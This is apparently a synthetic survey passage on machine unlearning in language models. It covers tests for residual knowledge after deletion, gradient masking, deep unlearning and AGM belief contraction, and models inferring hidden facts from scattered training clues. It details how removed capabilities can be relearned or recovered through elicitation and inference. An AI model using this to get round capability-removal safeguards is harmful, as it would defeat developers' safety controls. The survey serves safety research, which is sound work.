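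For these reasons, Hong and colleagues treat erasing the known vectors as necessary but not sufficient for thorough removal. They also chose concepts that had a clear vector, so the benchmark can't show how often concepts have one.

### Inserting the original model's features

In their restoration test, Jang and Lee tried to repair the forgotten computation. They used image classifiers pretrained on a very large photograph collection and then trained on ten classes, such as birds. To find features specific to a class, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features with only a few active at a time. Switching off 20 bird features in the original model cut its accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 percentage points and left the other classes almost unchanged.

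They then gave the edited model a picture of a bird and changed those features using the original model's values for the same picture:

new value = edited value + 10 × (original value − edited value)

If the model recognised the bird after the change, Jang and Lee counted the class as suppressed. They made one model by going back to the pretrained network and training it again without birds. It recognised no birds before the change and up to 99.6% of them afterwards. They conclude that it still had bird features from pretraining. When they used the one method that reset some of the layers and retrained them, the change recovered 0% of birds.

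These results are weaker evidence of stored knowledge than they seem, because the bird information comes from the original model. The change also overshoots the original values. A feature that is 2 in the original model and 0.5 in the edited model becomes 15.5. A high score therefore shows that the edited model's later layers can respond to a strong bird signal, but not that its earlier layers still produce one. A score of 0% after resetting layers may only mean that the new layers never learned to use bird features. When Jeon and colleagues retrained the last five layers of a different classifier, their index still showed about half of the excess information in the activations.

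### Letting the original model read the edited one

Patching in the other direction avoids part of this problem. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, take activations from the edited model, insert them into the original, and check whether the original can still produce the forgotten answer. They first do the same with activations from a retrained model, which shows how much the prediction should suffer when the knowledge is absent. For each layer,

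erasure = (drop with the edited model's activations) / (drop with the retrained model's activations)

where the drop is in the log-probability of the right answer. They limit the ratio to between 0 and 1 and average it over layers, giving more weight to layers where the retrained model's activations cause a larger drop. They call the result the Unlearning Depth Score. In one case the answer was "historical fiction". At layer 13, the retrained model's activations lowered the log-probability by 1.30 and the edited model's by 0.30, so only 23% of the knowledge at that layer counted as erased.

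The overall score for this answer was 0.21. A simpler method, the logit lens, gave 0.80. It applies the network's last step directly to each layer's activations to see which word it would output. The edit had apparently changed the format of the activations so that the last step couldn't decode them directly, but the original model's remaining layers still could.

Lee, Kim and Jo tested the score on 30 models that had trained on the forget set and 30 that hadn't. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation of the two groups and 0.5 is chance, it reached 0.971, compared with 0.947 for the best test of outputs and 0.927 for the logit lens. They then used it on 150 models edited with eight methods. In one model trained to answer "I don't know", the erasure score was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for names, titles and other details.

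The score depends on where the activations come from. Lee, Kim and Jo take them from the positions where the model is about to produce the answer, which in the Honus Wagner example is the end of the sentence, after extraction. If an edit stopped the model from copying the sport there but left the lookup at Wagner's name untouched, the score could be high even though half the mechanism was intact. Because the score is capped at 1, it also doesn't show when an edit disturbs the activations more than retraining would.

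### How activations scatter when a model knows nothing

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) look for signs of knowledge without locating any component. They take a question about Harry Potter, replace his name with an unfamiliar one, and subtract the second question's activations from the first's. This should cancel out the grammar and leave whatever the model associates with the name. Across many questions, the differences should point in similar directions if the model contains knowledge of the subject, and scatter if it doesn't.

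In ten language models, all nine measures of this kind separated questions about Harry Potter from questions about the invented authors in TOFU. This is good evidence that familiar subjects have a recognisable pattern, although famous and invented names may differ in ways other than familiarity.

The results after unlearning are much less clear. Peleg and colleagues used five methods to remove three subjects from three models, then tried to recover the knowledge. More scatter correlated with less recovery when they put examples in the prompt (−0.51), but with more recovery when they searched automatically for text that would elicit the answer (0.45) or adjusted the activations directly (0.48). Each correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the rankings.

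Peleg and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that drawing out an answer with examples needs one consistent direction, while the other attacks can use several. The three correlations also use different measures of scatter, so differences between the attacks may not fully explain the change of sign. Peleg and colleagues propose the measures as a check that takes little compute before running attacks, but a developer who doesn't know which attack to expect couldn't tell whether more scatter was good or bad.

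### The best place to edit may not be where the fact is

Hase and colleagues tested whether the best place to change a fact in a network is where the network stores it. They used 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at different layers, then edited one layer at a time with a method called ROME to make the model give a false answer.

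Hase and colleagues found that ROME's average score for changing the answer was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. They then tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, including erasing the fact, but tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the network has gathered at others.

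This is a serious problem for anyone who uses causal tracing to choose where to edit, but less of one for the mechanistic definition, because Hase and colleagues measured success by the model's answers. An edit that overrides a fact downstream changes the answer but only suppresses the fact, which stays in place. Guo, Syed and colleagues, who also judged edits by relearning and probes, found that location mattered a great deal when they looked for the lookup layers. The two papers are compatible if edits to many layers can suppress a fact but only some of those layers store it.

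### Components that take over

Ablation can also mislead, because other parts of a network may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated a layer of attention heads, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late MLPs, which normally reduce the score of the leading answer, also reduced it less. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes made up for about 70% of the lost score.

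Suppose a layer normally adds 10 points to the score for "baseball". After ablation, later layers add back 7, so the final score falls by only 3. Measuring the layer's importance by ablation would then underestimate it by a factor of more than three, and deleting the layer to remove the fact would leave most of the score intact.

McGrath and colleagues had expected ablating a layer to cause more damage than the loss of the layer's own contribution, since it might also break later layers that depend on it. They don't know why networks repair themselves. One earlier suggestion was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but their model was trained without it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same kind of compensation for single attention heads across several model families and sizes. The compensation was usually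 incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes adding back more than the ablation had removed.

To rule out backups, a tester would have to ablate components in combination, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. A network with 1,000 attention heads has about 500,000 pairs of heads and 166 million groups of three. Testing only heads would also miss backups in the MLPs or in directions that span many components. Networks often spread a concept across many vectors, each of which also contributes to other concepts.

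The mechanistic definition therefore has the same weakness as the search for the best elicitation procedure. A failed search covers only the places researchers looked and the kinds of mechanism they knew how to recognise. Showing that the known mechanism is gone is useful evidence that the capability is gone, but a developer shouldn't present it as proof.

### Whether there is a separate part to delete

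A capability may have no separate mechanism to find. In statistics, a sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the information in the data about some question. If Ann tosses a bent coin 100 times and gets 62 heads, the number 62 contains all the information in the tosses about how likely the coin is to land heads, but no part of that number can be traced to the 37th toss.

Training compresses a huge amount of text into weights that are useful for prediction. Nothing in training forces the network to store chemistry and cooking separately if the same weights help with both. A capability may therefore depend on the structure of the whole network, in which case removing it would mean rebuilding much of that network. A smaller edit could only disconnect the capability from the output, and a little fine-tuning would reconnect it.

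This fits the experiments with Korean, in which the edited network quickly relearned the language unless the researchers had first damaged and rebuilt much of the network.

The comparison with statistics is loose, though. If Ann remembers how the 37th toss landed, she can subtract it from the total, but a network's weights aren't simple totals. Networks also have more internal organisation than the number 62. The lookup layers and the Harry Potter vector show that at least some facts depend on some parts of the network more than others. The argument seems strongest for broad abilities, which draw on much shared knowledge, and weakest for isolated facts. It also applies only to networks trained in the usual way.

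### Reserving a place before training

A developer can instead train a network so that the unwanted capability collects in one place. Cloud and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2024, called gradient routing. A gradient is the set of changes to the weights that would reduce the error on a piece of text, and gradient routing controls which weights those changes are applied to. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) describes an improved version called selective gradient masking.

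They tested it by removing biology from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. In each block of layers, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. Then the method works as follows:

1. When the model trains on an article labelled as biology, it uses the whole network to make its predictions. The training program then sets the gradients for all the general weights to zero, so only the reserved weights change.
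2. When the model trains on an article from a set labelled as safe, the program temporarily sets the reserved weights to zero. The general weights learn to manage without them.
3. The model trains normally on everything else, which may include some biology that the labels missed.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The earlier version blocked gradients as they passed back through the network's activations. This also distorted the updates to other weights, and more of the unwanted knowledge ended up in the general weights.

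In step 3, unlabelled biology text can change any weight, but once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, they respond most to new text on the subject, which limits the leak into the other weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this leak in a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained with only 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

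To test relearning, the Wikipedia models were fine-tuned on a mixture of biology and other articles until they predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything.

| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
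| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Selective gradient masking did as well as the strictest filter while still training the model on articles about medicine and chemistry, so the model kept more knowledge of those subjects. But it needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability. Its slightly worse general performance may also explain part of its resistance to relearning. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a model trained using the weaker filter and stopped early to match its general performance, and the two relearned at similar rates towards the end.

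This is a good reply to the separability argument, since it shows that developers can make a fairly broad subject separable. It also makes the mechanistic definition easier to apply, because the training rules partly limit where the capability can be. Shilov and colleagues measured the leak by how well the model predicted text, so they would have missed a hidden remnant that didn't affect those predictions.

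The researchers' models were also thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones, and too weak for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities. They expect that, as with filtering, someone could get around the method by putting the missing information in the prompt. A developer must also decide what to remove before training begins. That is feasible for biology, but not for the judge's request, which came after the model had learned the date.

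## When the deleted fact follows from facts that are kept

A developer who finds and deletes the whole mechanism behind a fact may still not have removed the fact, because it may follow from others that the model keeps. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that must forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the edited model still answers that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone who asks both questions can work out the deleted fact.

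Retraining without the page that names Camila's child doesn't help either, if other pages name her husband and Wyatt's father.

### Everything that follows from what is left

Wu and colleagues write each fact as two names and a relation, and they use rules to state which facts imply others. The rule in Camila's case is

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

Let K be all the facts that the original model knows and R a list of rules. The deductive closure of K, written Ω(K, R), is the smallest set that contains K and everything the rules imply, including whatever follows from facts that the rules have just added. If an edit removes the facts in a set U, it has deeply unlearned the fact k when

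k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R)

For unlearning to be more than superficial, the deleted fact k must no longer follow from the facts that the model keeps. Wu and colleagues call unlearning superficial if the model stops giving k but k still follows from those facts.

A developer could meet this definition by deleting everything. Wu and colleagues therefore also define a minimal deletion set, where restoring any one of the deleted facts would let k follow again.

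There may be several such sets. Suppose the model knows four facts about the family:

- Camila's child is Wyatt.
- Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- Camila's husband is Xavier.
- Xavier's wife is Camila.

Suppose the rules also let anyone infer the husband fact from the wife fact. The developer can delete the child and father facts and keep the husband and wife facts, or keep the father fact and delete the other three. Deleting only the child and husband facts isn't enough, because the husband fact follows from the wife fact, and the child fact then follows from the husband and father facts.

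Both sets are minimal, although one has two facts and the other three. Camila's request doesn't specify which one to use. With the first, the model can no longer name Wyatt's father, and with the second it can no longer say that Camila and Xavier are married, though Xavier hasn't asked for either change.

### Scoring a partial deletion

Real edits rarely remove exactly one of these sets, so Wu and colleagues score them with two numbers. Recall is the largest share of any minimal deletion set M that the edit removed:

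recall = max over M of |U ∩ M| / |M|

If M* is the set that gives this maximum, accuracy is the share of all other facts that survived:

accuracy = |(K ∖ M*) ∖ U| / |K ∖ M*|

Suppose the model can state six unrelated facts as well as the four about the family, and an edit removes the child, the husband and one of the unrelated facts. This removes half of the two-fact set and two thirds of the three-fact set, so the edit's recall is 2/3, the larger fraction. Six of the seven facts outside the three-fact set survive, so its accuracy is about 86%.

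Recall equals 1 exactly when the deleted fact no longer follows from the facts that are kept. Any lower value, even 0.9, is a failure because the fact can still be derived in at least one way.

The maximum is hard to calculate because a deletion set must include at least one fact from every possible derivation, and there can be many such sets. Choosing one fact from each of 20 separate two-fact derivations gives 2²⁰ possible sets, or more than a million. Facts that appear in several derivations complicate the search, since each choice affects which others are still necessary. Wu and colleagues note that finding the best-matching set can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

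They settle for a random search. The program goes through the derivations of the deleted fact and, for each one that is still intact, picks a fact to remove. It does the same for the derivations of the facts it picked, then puts back any fact that didn't need to be removed. Repeated runs found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets for more than half of the facts in their data. The search may miss the best match, so the estimated recall can be too low but never too high.

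### Removing one fact from an invented family

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people across four generations, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts such as birth years and jobs, and 48 rules about families. They used invented data because they found real databases too incomplete. Some listed one country as another's neighbour without listing the reverse. They fine-tuned four language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on the invented facts, then tried to remove 55 of the family facts, one at a time.

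They used gradient ascent and three other methods. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes the model less likely to output the fact, but limits how far the model moves from the original. The task vector method trains a copy of the model on the fact until it overfits, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Who's Harry Potter also uses an overfitted copy, but lowers the probability of the tokens that overfitting made more likely.

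The table gives average accuracy once recall had reached at least 0.8.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 66% | 53% | 56% | 13% |
| Phi-1.5 | 62% | 41% | 56% | 21% |
| Llama 2 7B | 77% | 69% | 64% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 74% | 63% | 19% |

Every method lost more than a fifth of the other facts in order to forget one. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage, so most of the loss came from also removing the supporting facts, of which there could be more than ten. Facts close to the target were lost most often. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

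Unlearning probably worked less well than the table suggests, because at a recall of 0.8 the target fact still follows from the facts that remain. Wu and colleagues also tested each fact only with a direct question, and the models had learned the facts about the family by fine-tuning, which may have made them easier to suppress.

### Facts that only suggest the answer

The family rules treat every deduction as certain, but deductions are rarely certain outside an invented dataset. Even the rule about Camila is doubtful, since a man's wife isn't always the mother of his children.

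Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, replace certain rules with degrees of support. A model might forget who runs a company but still describe somebody as overseeing its operations, attending its board meetings and signing its executive decisions. None of these proves that the person is the chief executive, though together they make it likely. If G is the network of facts that the edited model still holds, with a confidence for each, and f scores how strongly those facts support the deleted fact e, the edit achieves γ-knowledge unlearning when

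f(G, e) ≤ γ

A model might forget that Mount Fuji is a volcano but keep the facts that it has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. One way to estimate whether a deleted fact can still be inferred like this is to start from its subject and take candidate facts from Wikidata, a public database. The edited model is asked whether each candidate is true, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the options, and the accepted facts are followed outward for a limited number of steps. A strong language model then judges whether the deleted fact can be inferred from the collected facts.

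Wei and colleagues found that testing a model only on the deleted fact overestimates how much it has forgotten. Related facts could substantially undermine the removal even when the model had low confidence in them.

The method has some weak points. It accepts a fact if the model picks "Yes" and the entropy of its three probabilities is at most 1 bit. Probabilities of 51% for "Yes" and 49% for "No" therefore pass, but 60% for "Yes" with the rest split equally fails, because the entropy is 1.37 bits. The search also depends on what Wikidata covers. And the judging model has presumably learned about Mount Fuji in training, so it might answer "Yes" without using the clues. Wei and colleagues wrote its instructions carefully and report that its verdicts closely matched those of human experts, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out for every fact.

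### Cutting the paths to a fact

If a model can infer a deleted fact from supporting facts, the obvious remedy is to find and delete enough of them. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method for this. In its example, a model forgets that Ron and Ginny Weasley, two characters in Harry Potter, are siblings, but keeps the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly Weasley.

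The method has three stages:

1. It searches for chains of facts that lead from Ron to Ginny. It asks the model about each person it reaches, and also reads the intermediate activations for names that the model doesn't mention in its answer.
2. A language model checks whether each chain really supports the deleted fact, and the program drops the chains that don't.
3. The program chooses the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining chain. The cost of deleting a fact is the model's confidence in it.

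Suppose the chain through Arthur has two facts with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and the chain through Molly has two with 0.7 and 0.95. The cut with the lowest total confidence deletes the facts at 0.8 and 0.7, for a total of 1.5, while deleting all four would total 3.35. Computers can find this cut quickly, unlike a deletion set in the general case, because every derivation here is a path through a network. The method doesn't work for derivations without this shape. For example, somebody might work out a birth year from several dates that no chain of people connects.

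Wang and colleagues tried to remove 100 facts from each of two open-weight models. These are their results with gradient ascent, on scales where 1 is best.

| Model | Facts deleted | Supporting chains weakened | Nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | The 100 targets | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
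| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Gemma4-31B | The 100 targets | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Deleting every supporting fact left Gemma unusable. The model still got a perfect score for forgetting, because the measure counts a chain of facts as broken if the model gets any fact in it wrong. Deleting only a minimum cut through the chains avoided most of that damage and still weakened more chains than deleting the targets alone.

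These scores are averages over chains, though, and one intact chain is enough to recover a fact. The search also misses chains. On Gemma, it found 1,376 valid chains, while a search guided by a network of facts built from the books found 2,794. Longer lists of targets also lowered the scores. On Qwen, the average over five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

Ranking facts by the model's confidence in them is convenient, but it may not reflect what people care about, because a model can be very sure of trivia and less sure of something important. Somebody has to decide which facts matter most. Philosophers encountered this requirement long before anyone tried to edit a language model.

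### The logic of giving up a belief

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the AGM theory of how a rational person should change their beliefs in 1985. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, where a similar difficulty arises when a legislature repeals a rule that other laws still imply.

The relevant part of the theory is contraction, which means giving up a belief without adopting its opposite. *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (Bonanno, 2023) gives the example of a prosecutor who thinks a defendant is guilty because he confessed, and then discovers that the confession was extorted. She should become open-minded about his guilt, but she has no reason to conclude that he is innocent.

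AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set K that already contains everything that follows from it. Write K ÷ p for the result of giving up p, and K + p for the result of adding p and all its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists six basic postulates for contraction, of which three matter most for unlearning:

- **Success:** p does not follow from K ÷ p, unless p is a truth of logic.
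- **Inclusion:** K ÷ p contains nothing that wasn't in K.
- **Recovery:** K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, so adding p back restores everything that was lost with it.

Success requires the same thing as deep unlearning. Inclusion rules out edits that replace a fact with a false one, such as those that gave athletes the wrong sport.

The theory uses remainders to find the ways of giving up p. A remainder is a subset of K that doesn't imply p but would if any other member of K were added, and the remainder set contains all of them. In the family example, if we treat the rules as part of the logic and consider only the four listed facts, one remainder contains the husband and wife facts and the other contains only the father fact. The two minimal deletion sets leave exactly these remainders. Wu and colleagues' definition therefore has the same structure as one that logicians had been using for almost 40 years.

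One option is to keep a single remainder, but the choice is usually too arbitrary. Another is to keep only what all the remainders share, but this usually deletes too much. In the family example, the two remainders share nothing, so all four facts would be deleted. The method recommended in AGM theory is partial meet contraction, which selects the best remainders and keeps what those share. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that an operation on a logically closed set of beliefs satisfies all six basic postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction.

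Choosing the "best" option requires ranking the beliefs. Gärdenfors proposed ranking them by epistemic entrenchment, roughly how useful each is for inquiry and decisions, and giving up the least entrenched first. A law of nature would normally outrank a single observation. A belief can't rank above anything it implies, because giving up the consequence means giving up the belief too.

The theory doesn't supply the ranking, however. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) points out that the theory offers little guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts. For Camila's family, a privacy lawyer might rank the marriage above Wyatt's father because marriages are public, while a genealogist might do the reverse, and logic doesn't determine which ranking is right.

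### What comes back with the deleted fact

Recovery is the most disputed of the postulates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel. The reader stops believing that Cleopatra had a child, and so also stops believing that she had a son or a daughter. Later, the reader learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery then requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for either came from the novel.

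This happens because K contains everything that follows from it. The belief that Cleopatra had a son implies "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". That conditional doesn't imply that she had a child, so a contraction that keeps as much as possible will keep it. Adding back the belief that she had a child then restores the belief that she had a son.

For unlearning, recovery would be a defect. *Belief Change based on Knowledge Measures* (Straccia and Casini, 2024) describes a way to measure what remains after a deletion. Its simplest measure of knowledge, in bits, is the number of yes-or-no statements minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of combinations of true and false still possible. If the three statements are that Camila's child is Wyatt, that Wyatt's father is Xavier, and that Camila's husband is Xavier, someone who knows all three are true has 3 bits.

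If the developer deletes the facts about the child and the father but keeps the husband and the rule, three combinations remain possible and about 1.42 bits of knowledge are left. A contraction that loses as little as possible can keep 2 bits, because it allows only one new combination, in which the deleted facts are both false. The additional knowledge it keeps is that Camila's child is Wyatt if and only if Wyatt's father is Xavier. Anyone who learned about the child elsewhere could restore that fact and recover the father as well.

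Bonanno defends recovery under a different reading of contraction, in which K ÷ p contains whatever a person believes both now and when supposing that p is false. When the person drops the supposition, the original beliefs return. This fits a filter that a developer can switch off, but it is a poor description of removal.

The main alternative, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson did much to develop, is to work with a belief base, a list of the beliefs a person holds independently. All other beliefs count as derived. If the base contains only "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter", giving up the belief that she had a child means deleting both, and the conditional goes too because nothing supports it. Adding back the belief that she had a child then restores neither of the deleted beliefs. One method for belief bases, kernel contraction, finds every minimal set of beliefs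 that implies p and removes at least one belief from each. This is very close to Wu and colleagues' random search.

Two people can hold the same beliefs on different bases. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob both believe the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob thinks Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party is against the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their earlier answers. The networks in the Korean experiment likewise gave the same answers but responded differently to further training.

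### Models that contradict themselves

AGM describes an ideal reasoner, but a language model doesn't give every answer that follows from its other answers, and the answers it does give can conflict. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes 12 open problems with treating edits to language models as belief revision.

Some of these problems concern whether the model has a single set of beliefs. It learned from many authors and may imitate different ones in different contexts, so a developer may not know whose beliefs an edit has changed. It may also be more like a database, which stores whatever people put into it, consistent or not. Training a model further to answer truthfully makes it more like a single believer, but nobody knows how much more.

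Other problems would remain even for a perfectly rational model. If a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, it should change the probability it assigns to the species being venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. Wei and colleagues' judge has to make estimates of this kind for every deleted fact.

To measure how far a model departs from the ideal, Hase and colleagues trained a small 83-million-parameter model on sentences about a simplified world with 100,000 facts. Some facts made others more likely. For example, where a person was educated affected their probable occupation. A separate statistical model calculated what a rational reader of the same sentences should conclude after each edit.

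After editing, the model gave the right answer 100% of the time on the sentences the edits targeted, but only 1% of the time on other questions whose answers should also have changed. One edit changed the university a woman had attended. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model's answer didn't change to match. The model was incoherent to begin with. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but they were off by an average of 0.22 before editing and 0.23 afterwards. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

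If deletion behaves like these edits, a developer who deletes someone's university will leave the occupation that hints at it. The contradictions cause a separate problem for AGM, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. A model with a single pair of conflicting answers would count as believing every sentence, including the deleted one. Wu and colleagues avoid this because their rules contain no negation. If a model named two different fathers for Wyatt, only some extra family relationships would follow.

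Logical closure is easier to defend when it isn't taken as a description of the model itself. The philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted a logically closed set of beliefs as what a person is committed to believing, whether or not they have worked it out. For a language model, the closure is what a careful reader could conclude from its answers.

### Who makes the deduction

A user can learn who Camila's child is in two ways. They can ask who her husband is and who Wyatt's father is, then combine the answers. Or they can ask a single question, and the model can combine the two facts itself and name the child. Wu et al., Wei et al. and Wang et al. all measure the first, since they collect facts from the model and leave the reasoning to rules or an outside judge.

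Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, come closer to the second. Their August 2026 benchmark tests the edited model with questions that require several steps of reasoning. For example, if the model has to forget that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, they ask on which continent he held citizenship. The questions take six logical forms, including chains like this one, elimination of alternatives, and reasoning backwards from a false consequence. They tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and measured how far accuracy fell compared with the original model.

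The results depended heavily on the form of the question. With the task vector method on Llama 3.1, accuracy fell by 63.5% on chains but only 27.6% on backward reasoning. With gradient ascent, it fell by 83% on chains and 33% on elimination. One method that changes how the model attends to important words raised accuracy by more than half on questions that apply a general rule to a case. Some of these differences may reflect how easy the questions are to guess, since elimination questions include information that rules out some wrong answers. Qian and colleagues also found that techniques for recovering forgotten answers often worked better on multi-step questions than on direct ones.

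But these questions reverse Camila's case, because the deleted fact is a step toward the answer. A model that replies "Europe" has probably kept some trace of Louis Joseph's citizenship, which would mean the fact was not fully removed in the first place. To test whether a model can rederive a fact, an evaluator needs a retrained model that learned about the husband and the father but never about the child. If that model names the child, the answer must come from reasoning or a lucky guess.

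The two kinds of deduction call for different precautions. When the model makes the deduction, a developer who controls access to it can block the final answer. This is suppression, but it may be enough. When the user makes the deduction, each of the model's answers is harmless by itself, so the developer would have to block questions about marriages and fathers. A model that can't combine the two facts today might also be able to after an update that improves its reasoning, even if the developer adds no new data about the family, whereas a user could already combine them.

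By Deeb and Roger's definition, the weights contain information about the child in both cases, because the child's identity can be inferred from the facts about the husband and the father. Their test avoids this complication by using facts that don't depend on one another.

What users already know can help a developer choose between minimal deletion sets. If Camila's marriage is in a public register, deleting the facts about husband and wife from the model achieves little, because a user can look up the marriage and ask the model only for Wyatt's father. The developer should then delete the fact about the father instead. If the marriage and Wyatt's father are both public, no edit to the model will protect Camila from somebody who looks them up.

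## When the deleted knowledge can be inferred or relearned from what is kept

Anyone who learns that Camila's husband is Wyatt's father can infer in one step that Wyatt is her child. Thousands of weak clues in the training data can also together reveal a deleted fact that no single document implies. A language model may combine those clues during training, before anyone asks it to reason about them.

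### An unnamed city and 25,225 distances

Suppose a developer removes every statement of a dangerous fact from the training documents, but the remaining documents still contain indirect evidence for it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) created a harmless version of this situation. They gave five real cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) labels such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on examples that gave only the distance or compass direction between a labelled city and a known one. One example gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km.

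A single exact distance places a city on a circle around Sydney. A second distance usually narrows this to two points, and a third shows which one is correct. The researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised. They also used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. The model trained once on each of 25,225 examples, 5,045 for each city. The researchers repeated this with ten copies of the model, changing the labels, the wording and the order of the examples.

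None of the examples asked for the labelled city's name, but when the researchers asked afterwards, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They also gave the right local food a probability of 57% when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

As a baseline, Treutlein and colleagues measured how often the fine-tuned models gave the same answer when the question contained a different label, because the model without fine-tuning often refuses to answer such questions. A model that knew the five cities but not which label belonged to which would score about 20%. They also put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, without letting it write out any reasoning, and it essentially failed to identify the cities. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the cities during training and weren't recalling distances when questioned.

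Other tasks gave similar results. In one, the models were fine-tuned only on the results of single coin tosses and had to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. Telling them apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The probabilities that the models reported were enough to correctly classify 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all 8 copies of GPT-4.

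However, the ability was unreliable, and results varied a lot between runs and with the wording of the question. The models could state some simple functions, such as x + 14, after seeing only inputs and outputs, but failed to learn others. When the examples came from a hidden mix of two functions, the models beat the baseline but did badly. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences needed to work out a dangerous fact.

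The experiment was also easier in two ways than the situation it imitates. Every training example was about the puzzle, whereas real clues are scattered among irrelevant documents. GPT-3.5 had also already learned a great deal about Paris, so it only had to link the label to the city. A model that was never trained on a dangerous fact has no stored answer to link the clues to.

### Whether stronger models infer more

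GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. Its average error in predicting distances between cities was about 180 km, compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5. They couldn't tell how much of the difference came from model size, because OpenAI hadn't published how the two models differ.

Later results are mixed. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version on descriptions of three invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that always answers in German, but no examples of their answers. The researchers then put example answers in the prompt and asked the model for its name. GPT-4o could identify Pangolin from German answers, but neither model could reliably name the other two chatbots. When the prompt contained answers made up mostly of words beginning with vowels, GPT-4o was less likely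 to give the right name, Axolotl, than when the prompt contained no answers.

Models can also draw conclusions about themselves. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several such findings from 2025. In one, a model fine-tuned on insecure code could state that the code it writes is insecure. In another, training a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds made it act as if it were from the nineteenth century in other contexts too.

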